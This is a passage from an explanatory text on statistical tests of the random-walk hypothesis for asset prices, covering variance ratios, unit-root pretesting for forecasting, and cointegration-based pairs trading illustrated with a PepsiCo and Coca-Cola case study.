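With constant volatility, the variance ratio has a standard error of about √(2(2q−1)(q−1)/(3qT)). Suppose 1,216 returns have first four autocorrelations of 0.05 each. Then VR(5) is 1.20, which is 3.2 standard errors above one, and Q is 12.2 against a critical value of 9.5, so both tests reject. If the four autocorrelations are instead 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, Q is still 12.2, but VR(5) is only 1.04 and the variance ratio test does not reject. The variance ratio is better at detecting patterns that build up in one direction, but it can miss patterns that cancel out.

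Lo and MacKinlay estimate the variance ratio from overlapping returns to use the data more fully. A record of 1,216 weeks contains 76 separate 16-week returns but 1,201 overlapping ones.

### Allowing for changing volatility

These standard errors are too small when volatility changes. If volatility is 1% for half of the sample and 3% for the other half, products of neighbouring returns are about nine times as large in the turbulent half, so the estimated autocorrelation depends mostly on that half. Its sampling variance is 64% higher than 1/T, and a 5% test rejects a true random walk about 13% of the time.

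Lo and MacKinlay's robust version estimates the sampling variance of each autocorrelation from the returns themselves. If x(t) is the return minus its average, this variance is

δ(k) = Σ x(t)²·x(t−k)² / (Σ x(t)²)²

δ(k) is about 1/T when volatility is constant and higher when large moves follow large moves. The sampling variance of VR(q) is Σ [2(1 − k/q)]²·δ(k), and the test statistic is VR(q) − 1 divided by the square root of that sum. In large samples the statistic follows the standard normal distribution, so the 5% limits are ±1.96.

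Portnaya (2026), in *The Bounce Has No Direction*, simulated unpredictable returns with strong volatility clustering and ran the VR(5) test at the 5% level. The ordinary test wrongly rejected in 10% to 12% of samples, and the robust test in 4% to 5%. When returns had an autocorrelation of 0.1, the robust test detected it 38% of the time with 512 returns and 94% of the time with 2,048.

Hong and colleagues found a flaw in the robust formula. It assumes, among other things, that a fall in price raises later volatility no more than a rise does, which is not true of shares. Their corrected formula gives the same result for q = 2 but often a weaker one at longer horizons. For a portfolio of small US companies between 1978 and 1994, the test statistic for VR(16) falls from 10.7 to 6.5. That is still a clear rejection, but a similar drop could change the conclusion in a short sample.

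The usual band on an autocorrelation chart also assumes constant volatility. *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025) compares it with a robust band, which allows for changing volatility and for the number of lags on the chart. For US excess returns (returns above the interest rate on safe assets), many autocorrelations lie outside the usual band, but only the first lies outside the robust one, and only by a tiny margin.

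Analysts typically calculate the variance ratio at several horizons q, which raises the chance of rejecting a true random walk. Chow and Denning (1993) correct for this by comparing the largest statistic with a stricter limit, about 2.49 for four horizons. *Variance Ratio Test*, a page in the manual for the statistics program EViews, applies their test to five currencies against the dollar over 1,139 weeks from 1974 to 1996, using horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 30 weeks. For the yen, the largest statistic is 4.3 with ordinary standard errors and 3.6 with robust ones, so the test rejects the random walk both times. With robust standard errors, it does not reject the random walk for the other four currencies.

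### The variance ratio against the Dickey-Fuller and Box-Pierce tests

Lo and MacKinlay used simulations to compare the variance ratio, Dickey-Fuller and Box-Pierce tests. When shocks had constant variance, all three rejected a true random walk at similar rates. When the variance changed over time, the robust variance ratio test was more reliable than the other two. It was also more powerful than the Box-Pierce test against the two kinds of unit-root series with predictable returns.

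Against their third alternative, a stationary autoregression, the variance ratio test matched the power of the other tests only with an appropriate sampling interval. For φ = 0.99, neighbouring daily returns have a correlation of −0.005, so VR(2) is 0.995, and a test would need about 150,000 days of data for a 50% chance of distinguishing it from one. VR(100) for the same series is 0.63, but estimating it well takes many separate 100-day periods. A variance ratio test therefore doesn't solve the shortage of data on slow mean reversion.

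### Weekly returns on US shares, 1962 to 1985

The best-known application is Lo and MacKinlay's study of 1,216 weeks of US share returns, from September 1962 to December 1985. They measured returns from Wednesday to Wednesday because daily prices contain more trading noise and monthly data would have left too few observations. The last column of the table shows the squared autocorrelation, which is the share of variance that a forecast based on last week's return explains.

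| Series | Autocorrelation of weekly returns | Share of next week's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Index with equal weight on every share | 0.30 | 9% |
| Smallest fifth of companies | 0.42 | 18% |
| Largest fifth of companies | 0.14 | 2% |
| Single shares, on average | −0.03 | about 0.1% |

The robust test rejected the random walk for the equal-weighted index in the full sample and in both halves. For the smallest companies, the test statistics ranged from 6.1 to 11.9, and the autocorrelation in the second half of the sample was 0.49. The evidence was weaker for the value-weighted index, and most of it came from the first half of the sample.

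Lo and MacKinlay also tested 625 single shares with complete records. The shares' average autocorrelation of −0.03 (−0.06 for the 100 smallest) was not significant. A portfolio can be much more predictable than the shares in it if their returns have a predictable component in common. For example, if a tenth of the variance of each share's return comes from a common component with an autocorrelation of 0.3, and the rest comes from unpredictable news about the company, a single share has an autocorrelation of only 0.03. In a portfolio of many shares the company news averages out, leaving the common component and its autocorrelation of 0.3. Lo and MacKinlay proposed a model of this kind and suggested that the bid-ask spread and infrequent trading could make the single-share figure negative.

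With four-week instead of one-week returns, the test mostly did not reject the random walk. For the equal-weighted index, the variance ratio of eight-week to four-week returns was 1.15, roughly what a short-lived pattern would produce. If weekly autocorrelations start at 0.3 and fade quickly, four-week returns have an autocorrelation of only about 0.10. With 304 four-week returns, the standard error is 0.057, so the expected test statistic is about 1.7, which is not significant. Evidence against the random walk remained strong only for the smallest companies, whose four-week returns had an autocorrelation of 0.23. Anyone who had tested only monthly data would probably have missed a pattern that explained 9% of the variance of weekly returns.

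Lo and MacKinlay warned against reading the rejection as evidence of an inefficient market, for the reasons LeRoy and Lucas had given, or as evidence of mean reversion. If a price is made up of a random walk and a temporary, mean-reverting part, its variance ratios are below one, and the evidence against a random walk should strengthen as q rises. They found ratios above one and test statistics that declined with q. A trader who took "not a random walk" to mean "reverts to its mean" would have sold the index after a rise, when the data favoured buying it.

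### Infrequent trading

The objection Lo and MacKinlay took most seriously was that stale prices might cause the pattern. If good news about the economy arrives late on Wednesday, large companies' share prices rise at once, but a small company's recorded price may date from a trade before the news and catch up only on Thursday. An index of both then seems to rise in two steps, although nobody could have bought the small shares at the old price.

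To measure this effect, they supposed that each share trades on any given day with probability p, independently of other shares and other days. The recorded return on a large equal-weighted index is then

p·m(t) + p(1−p)·m(t−1) + p(1−p)²·m(t−2) + …

where m(t) is the true market return on day t. Even if the true returns are unpredictable, the recorded ones have an autocorrelation of (1 − p)^k at lag k. If 10% of shares do not trade on a typical day, the daily autocorrelation is 0.10. The weekly figure is much lower because only the news of the last day or so spills over into the next week. It comes to 2.1%, compared with the 30% in the data.

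Even if half of all shares went untraded each day, which Lo and MacKinlay considered quite unrealistic, the weekly autocorrelation would be only 17%. Their formula implies that about two-thirds of shares would have to go untraded each day to produce 30%. Also, when a share did not trade, the database often recorded the midpoint between the bid and the ask, which may already have reflected the news.

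The model gives every share the same chance of trading, but some small shares may go untraded for days at a time, which would make the effect of stale prices larger. The gap between 2.1% and 30% is wide enough to support Lo and MacKinlay's conclusion that stale prices are not the whole explanation. Stale prices could still account for a sizeable part of the 42% for the smallest companies.

### Whether the pattern has lasted

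Hong and colleagues extended the weekly data to 2013. The table gives their estimates of VR(2), which is one plus the weekly autocorrelation.

| Portfolio | 1962–78 | 1978–94 | 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| Middle fifth | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Largest fifth | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.93 |

For small companies, the fall from 1.43 to 1.21 is statistically significant, and the share of variance explained drops from 18% to about 4%. The pattern in medium-sized companies has disappeared. For large companies, none of the three ratios differs significantly from one with robust standard errors, although with ordinary standard errors the 0.93 in the last period would have looked like a significant reversal. The autocorrelations for large companies in the earlier periods, 0.05 and 0.03, are well below Lo and MacKinlay's 0.14, perhaps because the two studies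 grouped companies differently. Hong, Linton and Zhang reported a similar weakening for the main UK share indices in an earlier version of the work, *Multivariate Variance Ratio Statistics* (2014).

They also developed a variance ratio for several assets at once. It replaces the variances with covariance matrices:

VR(q) = Σ^(−1/2)·Σ(q)·Σ^(−1/2) / q

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of one-week returns and Σ(q) is that of q-week returns. If no asset's returns are correlated with any asset's later returns, including its own, VR(q) is the identity matrix. Because VR(q) is symmetric, it cannot show which asset leads and which follows, so Hong and colleagues also calculated a one-sided version.

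From 1962 to 1994, the correlation between large companies' returns and small companies' returns one week later was 0.32. From 1994 to 2013 it was 0.17, still significant. Small companies' returns did not help predict large companies' returns in either period. For 1994–2013, the joint test on the three portfolios gave a statistic of 67, well above the critical value of 12.6, even though the medium and large portfolios had passed their own tests. To check whether changing rewards for risk could explain the result, Hong and colleagues removed the effect of three common risk factors from the returns of ten size-sorted portfolios. The test statistic fell from 127 to 97, still above the 1% critical value of 82.

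Lewellen (2021), in *Autocorrelation of stock and bond returns, 1960–2019*, found that the autocorrelation of daily US market returns changed sign, from 0.258 in 1960–1979 to −0.049 in 2000–2019. The share of variance explained fell from about 6.7% to 0.2%. In the later period, roughly 15% of a day's market return reversed over the following ten days. The financial crisis does not account for this, since the figure for 2010–2019 is almost the same. Treasury bond returns also switched from continuing to reversing. A forecaster who estimated a model on data from 1960–1979 and still used it in 2000–2019 would have bet in the wrong direction.

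The returns of individual shares tended to reverse in all three of the 20-year periods that Lewellen studied, but much of this is noise in traded prices. From 2000 to 2019, their average daily autocorrelation was −0.067 when measured with traded prices and only −0.012 with bid-ask midpoints. Portfolios of the smallest companies tended to keep moving in the same direction instead. A 1% gain in their value was followed by a further 0.16% over the next ten days in 2000–2019, compared with 1.3% in 1960–1979.

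Portnaya's tests extend the daily record to June 2026. For SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, the daily autocorrelation since 1993 is −0.081 and the two-day variance ratio, VR(2), is 0.919. The ordinary test statistic for the autocorrelation is −7.4, while the robust one for the variance ratio is −3.5, so volatility clustering accounts for about half of the apparent evidence. A forecast based on the autocorrelation would explain about 0.65% of the variance of the next day's return. Across 21 assets, Portnaya found daily reversals in share indices and government bonds, but no statistically significant ones in commodities, currencies or cryptocurrencies.

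Portnaya also ran a test that used only the direction of SPY's returns, similar to the sign-based variance ratios Wright proposed in 2000. The fund moved in the same direction on consecutive days about 49.1% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.11). If returns were normally distributed, an autocorrelation of −0.081 would imply about 47.4%. Portnaya concludes that the effect concerns the size of moves and not their direction, and attributes it to bid-ask bounce and stale prices. This explanation is hard to accept because, by Portnaya's own calculation, the bounce would require a spread at least ten times the actual one, and stale prices make an index's autocorrelation positive, as Lo and MacKinlay showed. The figures fit better with reversals that mostly follow very large moves, since a sign test counts a 5% fall the same as a 0.1% fall.

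Patterns in returns may also appear only in some periods. *An adaptive L2-type test for high-dimensional white noise* (2026) tests the returns of S&P 500 shares jointly, in one-year windows that move forward five days at a time. The test does not reject unpredictability in the early windows, before the 2008 financial crisis. It does reject it during the crisis, and the last window in which it does so runs from April 2009 to April 2010. However, one rival test in the same paper does not reject in any window, and the p-values of another jump around between neighbouring windows. The evidence that returns became predictable during the crisis therefore depends on the choice of test.

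### Patterns that these tests miss

Autocorrelations and variance ratios detect only linear patterns. For example, if each return is a coin toss of +1 or −1 plus half the product of the two previous tosses, 20% of the variance of the next return is predictable, yet every autocorrelation is zero and every variance ratio is one.

Martingale-difference tests check whether the return is uncorrelated with many functions of past returns as well as with the past returns themselves. For example, suppose a price tends to rise after any large move, up or down. If rises and falls are equally common, the next return is uncorrelated with the last one but correlated with its square. Hong and colleagues cite tests of this type by Yongmiao Hong and Yoon-Jin Lee (2005) and by Carlos Escanciano and Carlos Velasco (2006).

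These tests usually check one lag at a time, so they would still miss the coin-toss pattern, in which the two previous tosses help predict the next only when used together. An analyst could look for it by testing products of pairs of past returns. The last 20 returns form 190 pairs, and about nine or ten of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

Linton and Smetanina (2014), in *Mean Ratio Statistic for measuring predictability*, took another approach, using actual prices instead of their logarithms. If a price is a martingale apart from steady growth, its average growth over q periods equals its average one-period growth raised to the power q. Their statistic is the ratio of the two:

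E[P(t+q)/P(t)] / (E[P(t+1)/P(t)])^q

For q = 2, the statistic differs from one only if neighbouring returns are correlated. For q = 3 and above, it also includes the average product of three or more returns, which is not zero in the coin-toss example. That extra term is tiny at short horizons. If each toss moves the price by 1%, the term is about 0.0000005, whereas an autocorrelation of 0.3 would add about 0.00003 at q = 2. Linton and Smetanina acknowledge that the statistic behaves much like a variance ratio at short horizons. They could not reject the martingale until the horizon reached about 90 days for daily S&P 500 prices and about 100 days for IBM shares.

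Like the ADF test, all the single-price tests use only the price's own past. They therefore miss the tendency of large companies' returns to lead those of small ones, and any predictive information outside prices, such as order flow (the balance between buying and selling).

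## Using the test result to choose a forecasting model

After testing a price, an analyst still has to choose a model to fit. A model in differences treats the price as having a unit root and forecasts its changes. A model in levels assumes that the price returns to a mean or trend line and forecasts how much of the current gap between them will close.

Suppose a log price is 10% above its trend line and the estimated φ is 0.97. The levels model forecasts that the gap will shrink to 9.7% tomorrow and to 5.4% in 20 days. The simplest differences model adds the average past change to today's price for each day ahead, so the forecast gap stays at about 10%. The choice of model therefore changes tomorrow's forecast by only about 0.3 percentage points, but it changes the 20-day forecast by about 4.6 points.

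### Always difference, never difference, or test first

A forecaster can always model differences, always model levels, or pretest, which means using a unit-root test to choose between them. In *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, Diebold and Kilian (1999; journal version 2000) compared all three strategies by simulation. Each simulated series was a linear trend plus a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ equal to 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 or 1, and had between 25 and 1,000 observations. They forecast each series 1 to 100 periods ahead and averaged the squared errors over 20,000 trials per case. The pretest was a Dickey-Fuller test with a trend at the 5% level.

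The table shows how the two fixed strategies compared.

| True φ | More accurate model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Differences in every case, above all with short samples and long horizons |
| 0.99 | Differences up to about 600 observations, then levels by a small margin |
| 0.97 | Levels in much of the range, but differences with short samples and long horizons |
| 0.9 | Levels, except in smaller samples |
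| 0.5 | Levels in every case |

When φ is 0.99 or 0.97, the series has no unit root, so the differences model is false. It still often forecasts better than the true model, which is the levels model, because the true model's coefficients have to be estimated and least squares tends to underestimate φ. With 100 observations, a trend in the regression and a true φ of 0.99, the average estimate is about 0.9. With that estimate, the levels model forecasts that 65% of the gap between the series and its trend line will close over ten periods, when the true figure is about 10%. The differences model forecasts that none of the gap will close, which is much nearer the true figure.

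Short samples also occasionally produce an estimate of φ above one, which makes the levels forecast diverge as the horizon grows. When Diebold and Kilian replaced these explosive forecasts with differences forecasts, accuracy in small samples improved a great deal, but the overall pattern stayed the same. They describe differencing as insurance against a badly estimated φ, though it means ignoring any mean reversion.

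The differences model's extra error is largest at long horizons. If φ is below one and known exactly, its expected squared error at horizon h is 2/(1 + φ^h) times that of the levels model, which restates the (1 − φ^h)/2 result. This ratio approaches 2 as h grows. The levels forecast approaches the trend line, so its error is the future price's deviation from that line. The differences forecast starts from today's price, so its error also includes today's deviation. With φ = 0.9 and shocks of 1%, the long-run root-mean-square error is 2.3% for levels and 3.2% for differences.

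### Why the pretest beats routine differencing

The pretest was at least as accurate as always differencing for almost every sample size and horizon. When φ is close to one, the Dickey-Fuller test rarely rejects, so the pretest nearly always selects the differences model, which forecasts well in those cases. When φ is far below one, the test nearly always rejects, and the pretest selects the levels model. The test's low power does little harm to forecasts, because the mean reversion it misses is mostly mean reversion that the forecaster could not have used to improve them.

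The pretest does less well against a policy of always using levels. For φ of 0.9 and 0.97, Diebold and Kilian found a range of small to moderate sample sizes where the levels model already forecast better but the test usually failed to reject a unit root. A more powerful test such as DF-GLS would help in that range, but it could make forecasts worse where the differences model, though false, forecasts better. They add that there is nothing special about the 5% level, and that a less strict test might lead to better forecasts.

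They then compared pretesting with forecasting in levels again, using trends and shocks typical of each data frequency. For daily data, they used the Dow Jones index from 1974 to April 1998.

| Data | Observations | Periods ahead | Pretest is more accurate than levels when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 40–160 | 1–100 | φ is 0.97 or higher, or φ is 0.9 and there are at most 70 observations |
| Quarterly | 80–200 | 1–16 | φ is 0.97 or higher |
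| Monthly | 240–480 | 1–48 | φ is 0.99 or higher |
| Daily | 360–720 | 1–90 | φ is 1, or φ is 0.99 and there are fewer than 600 observations |

One recommendation for daily data is to test for a unit root only if the autoregressive coefficient φ is 0.99 or higher, and otherwise to model levels. This looks circular, since the true φ is unknown. But estimates for daily series are usually well above 0.99, and because they are biased downward, the true value is probably higher still. A daily share price or index therefore qualifies for the test. The gap between two related prices often reverts faster, so it may not qualify.

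The simulated series had constant volatility and no correlation between returns beyond what mean reversion creates. Real daily returns have changing volatility and other sources of correlation, so the thresholds in the table are rough.

### How much the choice matters for the next day

Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, worked out the accuracy of one-step forecasts in large samples. Any forecast of the next value misses by at least the next shock, which has variance σ². The formulas give the extra squared error on top of that. For the differences model with a drift it is

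(σ²/T) · (1 − c)²·(1 − e^(2c)) / (−2c)

where c = T(φ − 1) as before. With an exact unit root this is σ²/T, the cost of estimating the drift. The levels model with a trend costs 6σ²/T at a unit root, a figure that Kejriwal, Nguyen and Yu (2022), in *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends*, give, and about 5σ²/T when the series reverts quickly.

For a log price with a daily φ of 0.99, the extra error as a share of one day's shock variance is:

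| Days of data | Differences | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.0% | 2.0% to 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.5% to 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.55% | 0.25% to 0.3% |

With one year of prices, the differences model forecasts clearly better, even though it is false. The two models perform equally well after about four years of data. Even with eight years, when an ADF test with a trend has a 61% chance of rejecting a unit root, the levels model reduces the squared error of the next day's forecast by only about 0.25%.

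Hansen nevertheless cautions strongly against pretesting. For moderate values of −c, the pretest forecast has a much larger extra error than the levels model. Hansen argues that Diebold and Kilian missed this because they looked only at cases where φ was extremely close to one or far from it. That is not quite fair, since their grid includes φ = 0.97 with 400 observations (c = −12), and they reported the band where the pretest does worse. Hansen also leaves out the unavoidable shock, which makes the gaps between forecasts look large. At c = −12 and 400 observations, the differences model's total extra error is under 2% of σ². Diebold and Kilian mostly discussed longer horizons, where a wrong model adds more error.

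### What each result supports

Failing to reject a unit root supports modelling returns, but not any particular model of returns. Diebold and Kilian's differences model is a random walk with drift only because they built their series without other patterns. Hansen's unit-root model also contains lagged returns, and estimating each one's coefficient adds σ²/T to the extra error. A lagged return therefore improves the forecast when the autocorrelation it captures is larger in magnitude than about 1/√T, or 0.03 with 1,000 days of data. An autocorrelation of −0.08, like the one Portnaya found in the S&P 500 fund, would reduce the next day's error variance by about 0.65%, while estimation would add 0.1%. Modelling mean reversion with φ = 0.99 would reduce it by 0.5%, but estimation would add about as much. For forecasting tomorrow's return, including the lagged return matters more than deciding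 whether prices have a unit root.

A rejection supports a model in levels if the analyst has ruled out bid-ask noise and the other causes of false rejections. The analyst should then work out how much the model can improve forecasts at the chosen horizon. With φ = 0.99, the gain is large over a year and almost zero over a day. The model should also include lagged returns, because a price can revert slowly to its mean and still have correlated daily returns.

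Forecasters who use dozens of series in one model usually test each series to decide which to difference. *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (2019) treats this testing as a multiple-testing problem.

### Averaging the two models

A pretest makes an all-or-nothing choice on the strength of a noisy statistic. If the critical value is −3.41, a statistic of −3.3 gives the differences forecast and a statistic of −3.5 gives the levels forecast, although the evidence is almost the same. Hansen proposes a weighted average of the two forecasts instead. The weight on the levels model is

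w = 1 − 2/F if F is above 2, and 0 otherwise

with F = T·(σ̃² − σ̂²)/σ̂², where σ̃² and σ̂² are the error variances of the differences and levels models. F measures how much the fit worsens when the analyst drops both the lagged level and the trend. If the trend adds nothing on its own, F is roughly the square of the Dickey-Fuller statistic. A statistic of −3.3 then gives the levels model a weight of 0.82, and a statistic of −3.5 gives it 0.84.

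In Hansen's calculations, the average had a smaller error than the levels model for every value of c, and its in-sample error was still about 15% smaller at c = −20. Simulations with 50 and 200 observations gave similar results. When Hansen also averaged over different numbers of lagged returns, using up to 26 models, the error fell further.

The rule still gives the levels model too much weight when the price is a random walk. Hansen's figures imply that F averages about 6.3 in that case, which would give the levels model a weight of 0.68 when the ideal weight is zero. Kejriwal and colleagues used a different rule and also found that averaging beat the differences model unless c was very close to zero. Many asset prices may have a c that close to zero. A share price with a daily φ of 0.999 and four years of data has c = −1, so the plain differences model is probably the better choice for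 it.

Kejriwal and colleagues choose the weights from past forecasting performance. At each past date, they fit both models to the data then available, forecast h periods ahead and record the errors. They then pick the weight that would have minimized the sum of squared errors. They tested this on 123 monthly US economic series, forecasting 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead from 1970 to 2018. Averaging models with and without an imposed unit root, and with different numbers of lags, beat selecting a single model by the same criterion for 77% of the series at one month and 65% at twelve. Their benchmark was an autoregression in levels with 12 lagged changes. For market prices, that benchmark is much easier to beat than a no-change forecast.

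### Trading the gap between two prices

Traders most often act on a unit-root rejection when the test is run on the gap between two prices. Even if two share prices each have a unit root, some combination of them may be stationary, in which case they are cointegrated. When the gap is unusually wide, the trader buys the relatively cheap share and shorts the relatively expensive one, and profits if the gap closes. The trader doesn't need to know which price will move.

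High correlation between returns does not imply cointegration. Suppose two log prices are random walks with daily shocks of 1% and a correlation of 0.9. Their difference is also a random walk, with daily shocks of 0.45%. Over a year the gap typically moves by about 7%, and it has no tendency to revert.

Robert Engle and Clive Granger proposed a simple test in 1987. The analyst first checks that each log price has a unit root, and then regresses one on the other:

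p₁(t) = α + β·p₂(t) + u(t)

The coefficient β is the hedge ratio. If it is 1.5, a 1% rise in the second price goes with a 1.5% rise in the first, so the trader holds 1.5 dollars of the second share against each dollar of the first. The residual u(t) is usually called the spread. The analyst runs an ADF regression on the spread, and rejecting a unit root is evidence that the prices are cointegrated.

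The ordinary critical values do not apply. Least squares chooses α and β to make the spread as small as possible, so even two unrelated random walks produce a spread that seems to hug its mean. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, simulated the correct ones. These are the 5% values for large samples:

| Number of series | Constant | Constant and trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary ADF test) | −2.86 | −3.41 |
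| 2 | −3.34 | −3.78 |
| 3 | −3.74 | −4.12 |
| 6 | −4.71 | −4.98 |

An analyst who used the ordinary critical value of −2.86 for a pair with a fitted hedge ratio would reject the unit-root null for more than 10% of unrelated pairs. The ordinary value is correct if theory fixes the hedge ratio in advance, as it might for two share classes of the same company, because the ratio is then not estimated.

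MacKinnon notes that the test statistic depends on which price is on the left of the regression, so it is sensible to try it both ways when the first result is close to the critical value. MacKinnon also notes that the values in the "Constant" column assume the prices have no drift, so they can mislead for shares, which usually do. Adding a time trend to the regression fixes this but makes the critical value stricter, at −3.78.

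*A Residuals-Based Nonparametric Variance Ratio Test for Cointegration* (Reichold, 2022) applied several tests of this type to daily prices of the four largest cryptocurrencies, and the tests disagreed. Most of them require the analyst to choose a number of lags or a similar quantity, and Reichold notes that this choice can also affect the result.

If the spread follows an autoregression with coefficient φ, its half-life is the h at which φ^h equals one half:

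h = ln(0.5)/ln(φ)

For φ = 0.95, the half-life is 13.5 days. Traders use it to judge how long they will have to hold a position and whether the profit will cover the cost of trading.

Trading costs also make cointegration harder to detect. Traders can't profit from closing a gap smaller than the cost of the trade, so the spread may wander near its mean and revert only when it is wide. *On the Power and Size Properties of Cointegration Tests* (2017) simulated spreads for one day of minute prices. When φ was 0.95 at every spread width, the ADF test detected the reversion 64% of the time. When reversion started only outside a central band, the rate fell to between 9% and 58%, depending on how wide the band was and how abruptly reversion began.

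### PepsiCo and Coca-Cola

In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, Graziano (2026) applied the whole procedure to one well-known pair, using daily closing prices adjusted for dividends and share splits. Graziano estimated the statistical relationship on data from 2013–2018, chose the trading rule on data from 2018–2023, and kept the data from 2023 onwards for a final test.

In the first period, the ADF test did not reject a unit root in either log price. The statistics were −1.55 for PepsiCo and −1.66 for Coca-Cola, against a critical value of −2.86. Regressing PepsiCo's log price on Coca-Cola's gave a hedge ratio of 1.662. The Engle-Granger test on the spread rejected the null of no cointegration at the 5% level (p = 0.033). The spread's estimated φ was 0.9785, which gives a half-life of 31.9 trading days.

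These results are respectable but not overwhelming. A p-value of 0.033 corresponds to a statistic of about −3.5, which narrowly passes the −3.34 cut-off for a pair. It would have looked significant at the 1% level in the ordinary ADF table. With about 1,250 observations, φ has a standard error of roughly 0.006, so the half-life could plausibly be from three weeks to more than three months. Even if φ is exactly right, the best forecast explains only 1.1% of the variance of the spread's next daily change, and 25% of the variance of its change over a full half-life.

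Graziano's trading rule measures how many standard deviations the spread is from its mean. It opens a position when the spread passes an entry threshold and closes it when the spread falls below an exit threshold. Out of 901 threshold combinations, entry at 2.15 and exit at 0.50 had the highest Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, scaled to a year) in 2018–2023. The results below are for a starting capital of $100,000, after trading costs of 0.20%.

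| Test | Trades | Sharpe ratio | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023, best thresholds | 9 | 0.67 | +$16,941 |
| The same without February–April 2020 | 8 | 0.28 | +$5,759 |
| 2020, thresholds chosen on 2018–2019 | 12 | 2.14 | +$13,794 |
| 2021, thresholds chosen on 2019–2020 | 1 | −0.07 | −$391 |
| 2022, thresholds chosen on 2020–2021 | 1 | −0.50 | −$2,796 |
| From 2023, everything fixed in advance | 1 | −1.19 | −$28,131 |

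There were warnings before the final test. Most of the profit came from the market turmoil at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the spread jumped and quickly came back. Graziano also calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the number of rules tried. It was 0.423, and convincing evidence of skill would need about 0.95. The correction may be somewhat harsh because many of the 901 rules make nearly the same trades and so aren't separate attempts. But the evidence would not be strong under any correction, because the strategy made only eight trades outside the crisis.

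In the final test, the rule opened one position early in 2023 and never closed it, because the spread never returned to the exit threshold. With φ = 0.9785, a gap of 2.15 standard deviations should shrink to 0.5 in about 67 trading days, but the position was still open when the data ended in 2026. The loss was about 15 times the average profit per trade in the training period. This is a typical danger of betting on mean reversion without a limit on losses or time, because losses grow when the spread fails to revert and the rule keeps the position open as the gap widens.

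Re-estimating the hedge ratio on data from 2023 onwards gave −0.24 instead of 1.66, so the two shares had been moving in opposite directions. The Engle-Granger test no longer rejected the null hypothesis of no cointegration (p = 0.12). To check whether the old hedge ratio was the only problem, Graziano tried two versions of the strategy that update it. One re-estimated the regression on the last 504 days and lost $27,163 on a single trade. The other used a Kalman filter, which adjusts the ratio a little with each new price, and lost $32,752 on five trades.

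Graziano therefore attributes the failure to a change in the relationship itself. The spread stopped reverting, or reverted much more slowly than before, and a better hedge ratio could not fix that. Graziano adds that one trade cannot settle the cause, and that the later cointegration test has little power in such a short sample. The prices may also never have been cointegrated, in which case the 2013–2018 result was a false rejection, which the test produces 5% of the time when there is no cointegration. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the trader's loss is the same under both.

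### Searching over many pairs

Graziano started with a single pair that has an obvious economic link, but many traders test every pair in an index. The 500 companies in the S&P 500 form 124,750 pairs. If none of them were cointegrated, a 5% test would still wrongly identify about 6,200 as cointegrated. Traders who then keep the pairs with the shortest half-lives or the best past profits are selecting the most extreme chance results.

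Screening pairs by correlation first reduces the number of cointegration tests, but it does not ensure that the remaining pairs are cointegrated. *Parameters Optimization of Pair Trading Algorithm* (2024) kept the 872 pairs from the S&P 500 with a correlation above 0.8, then ran a cointegration test at the 5% level, which removed only one of them. The paper concludes that high correlation almost guarantees passing the test, and calls the test a mere confirmation. This result is a reason to doubt the test, because correlated random walks need not be cointegrated and a good test should remove many such pairs. The test may have used returns instead of prices, which would explain the result because a spread between returns is nearly always stationary.

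According to LeCompte's summary, *Essential Assumption of Pairs Trading Wrong?*, Matthew Clegg found that only 4.5% to 7.2% of the S&P 500 pairs that tested as cointegrated in one year did so again in the next, between 2002 and 2012. A test at the 5% level would give about the same rate if no pair were cointegrated. Low power could explain part of this, because a pair with a 32-day half-life would pass a one-year test at most about one time in eight, even if the relationship were stable. But a pair with a half-life of a week would pass almost every year, so the figures show that stable, fast-reverting pairs are rare among large US companies.

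The textbook chapter *Discovering pairs* points out that a company's fortunes can change quickly through management decisions, competition or bad news that affects one company in a pair but not the other. Each such event permanently moves the spread between their prices. Adjusting the hedge ratio doesn't help, because the news changes the level to which the spread would return.

Farago and Hjalmarsson reach a similar conclusion from the profits that cointegration would imply. As Quantpedia's *Is Equity Pairs Trading Profitable Due to Cointegration?* reports, they show that if share returns are only weakly correlated over time, cointegrated pairs would offer very high Sharpe ratios. For a spread that follows a first-order autoregression, a trader who ignores costs and scales the position to the gap would earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about

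√(252·(1 − φ)/(1 + φ))

With φ = 0.9785, one pair has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.65, and 25 such pairs with independent spreads would have a ratio of about 8.3, compared with a long-run ratio of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for a broad share index. If such opportunities were common, traders would have competed them away, so Farago and Hjalmarsson suggest that cointegration between individual shares may not exist, and that profits from pairs trading come from a weaker or less stable kind of co-movement.

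A trader who wants to search anyway can divide the data by date, as Graziano did, then look for candidates in the first period and test them on the second with the hedge ratio and thresholds fixed. If 100 pairs pass the first test and about five of those pass a 5% test on the second period, that is no more than chance would produce. The second period works as a check only once, because a trader who changes the rules and tests on it again has made it part of the search.

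## What can be forecast when past prices say little

A random-walk result from one price series covers only the information in that series. Suppose the balance of buying and selling in one minute explains 10% of the variance of the next minute's return, and each minute's balance is independent of everything before it. The returns are then independent of one another, so the price is a random walk in the strictest sense, and a test on past prices will reject the random walk no more often than chance. But a forecaster who sees the balance can still explain 10% of the variance of the next minute's return.

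The outside information that helps forecast prices depends on the horizon. Over seconds it is mostly order flow, and over a month it is slow-moving quantities such as dividends relative to prices. The size of the next price move, as opposed to its direction, can be forecast at nearly every horizon.

### Seconds to minutes: trades and the order book

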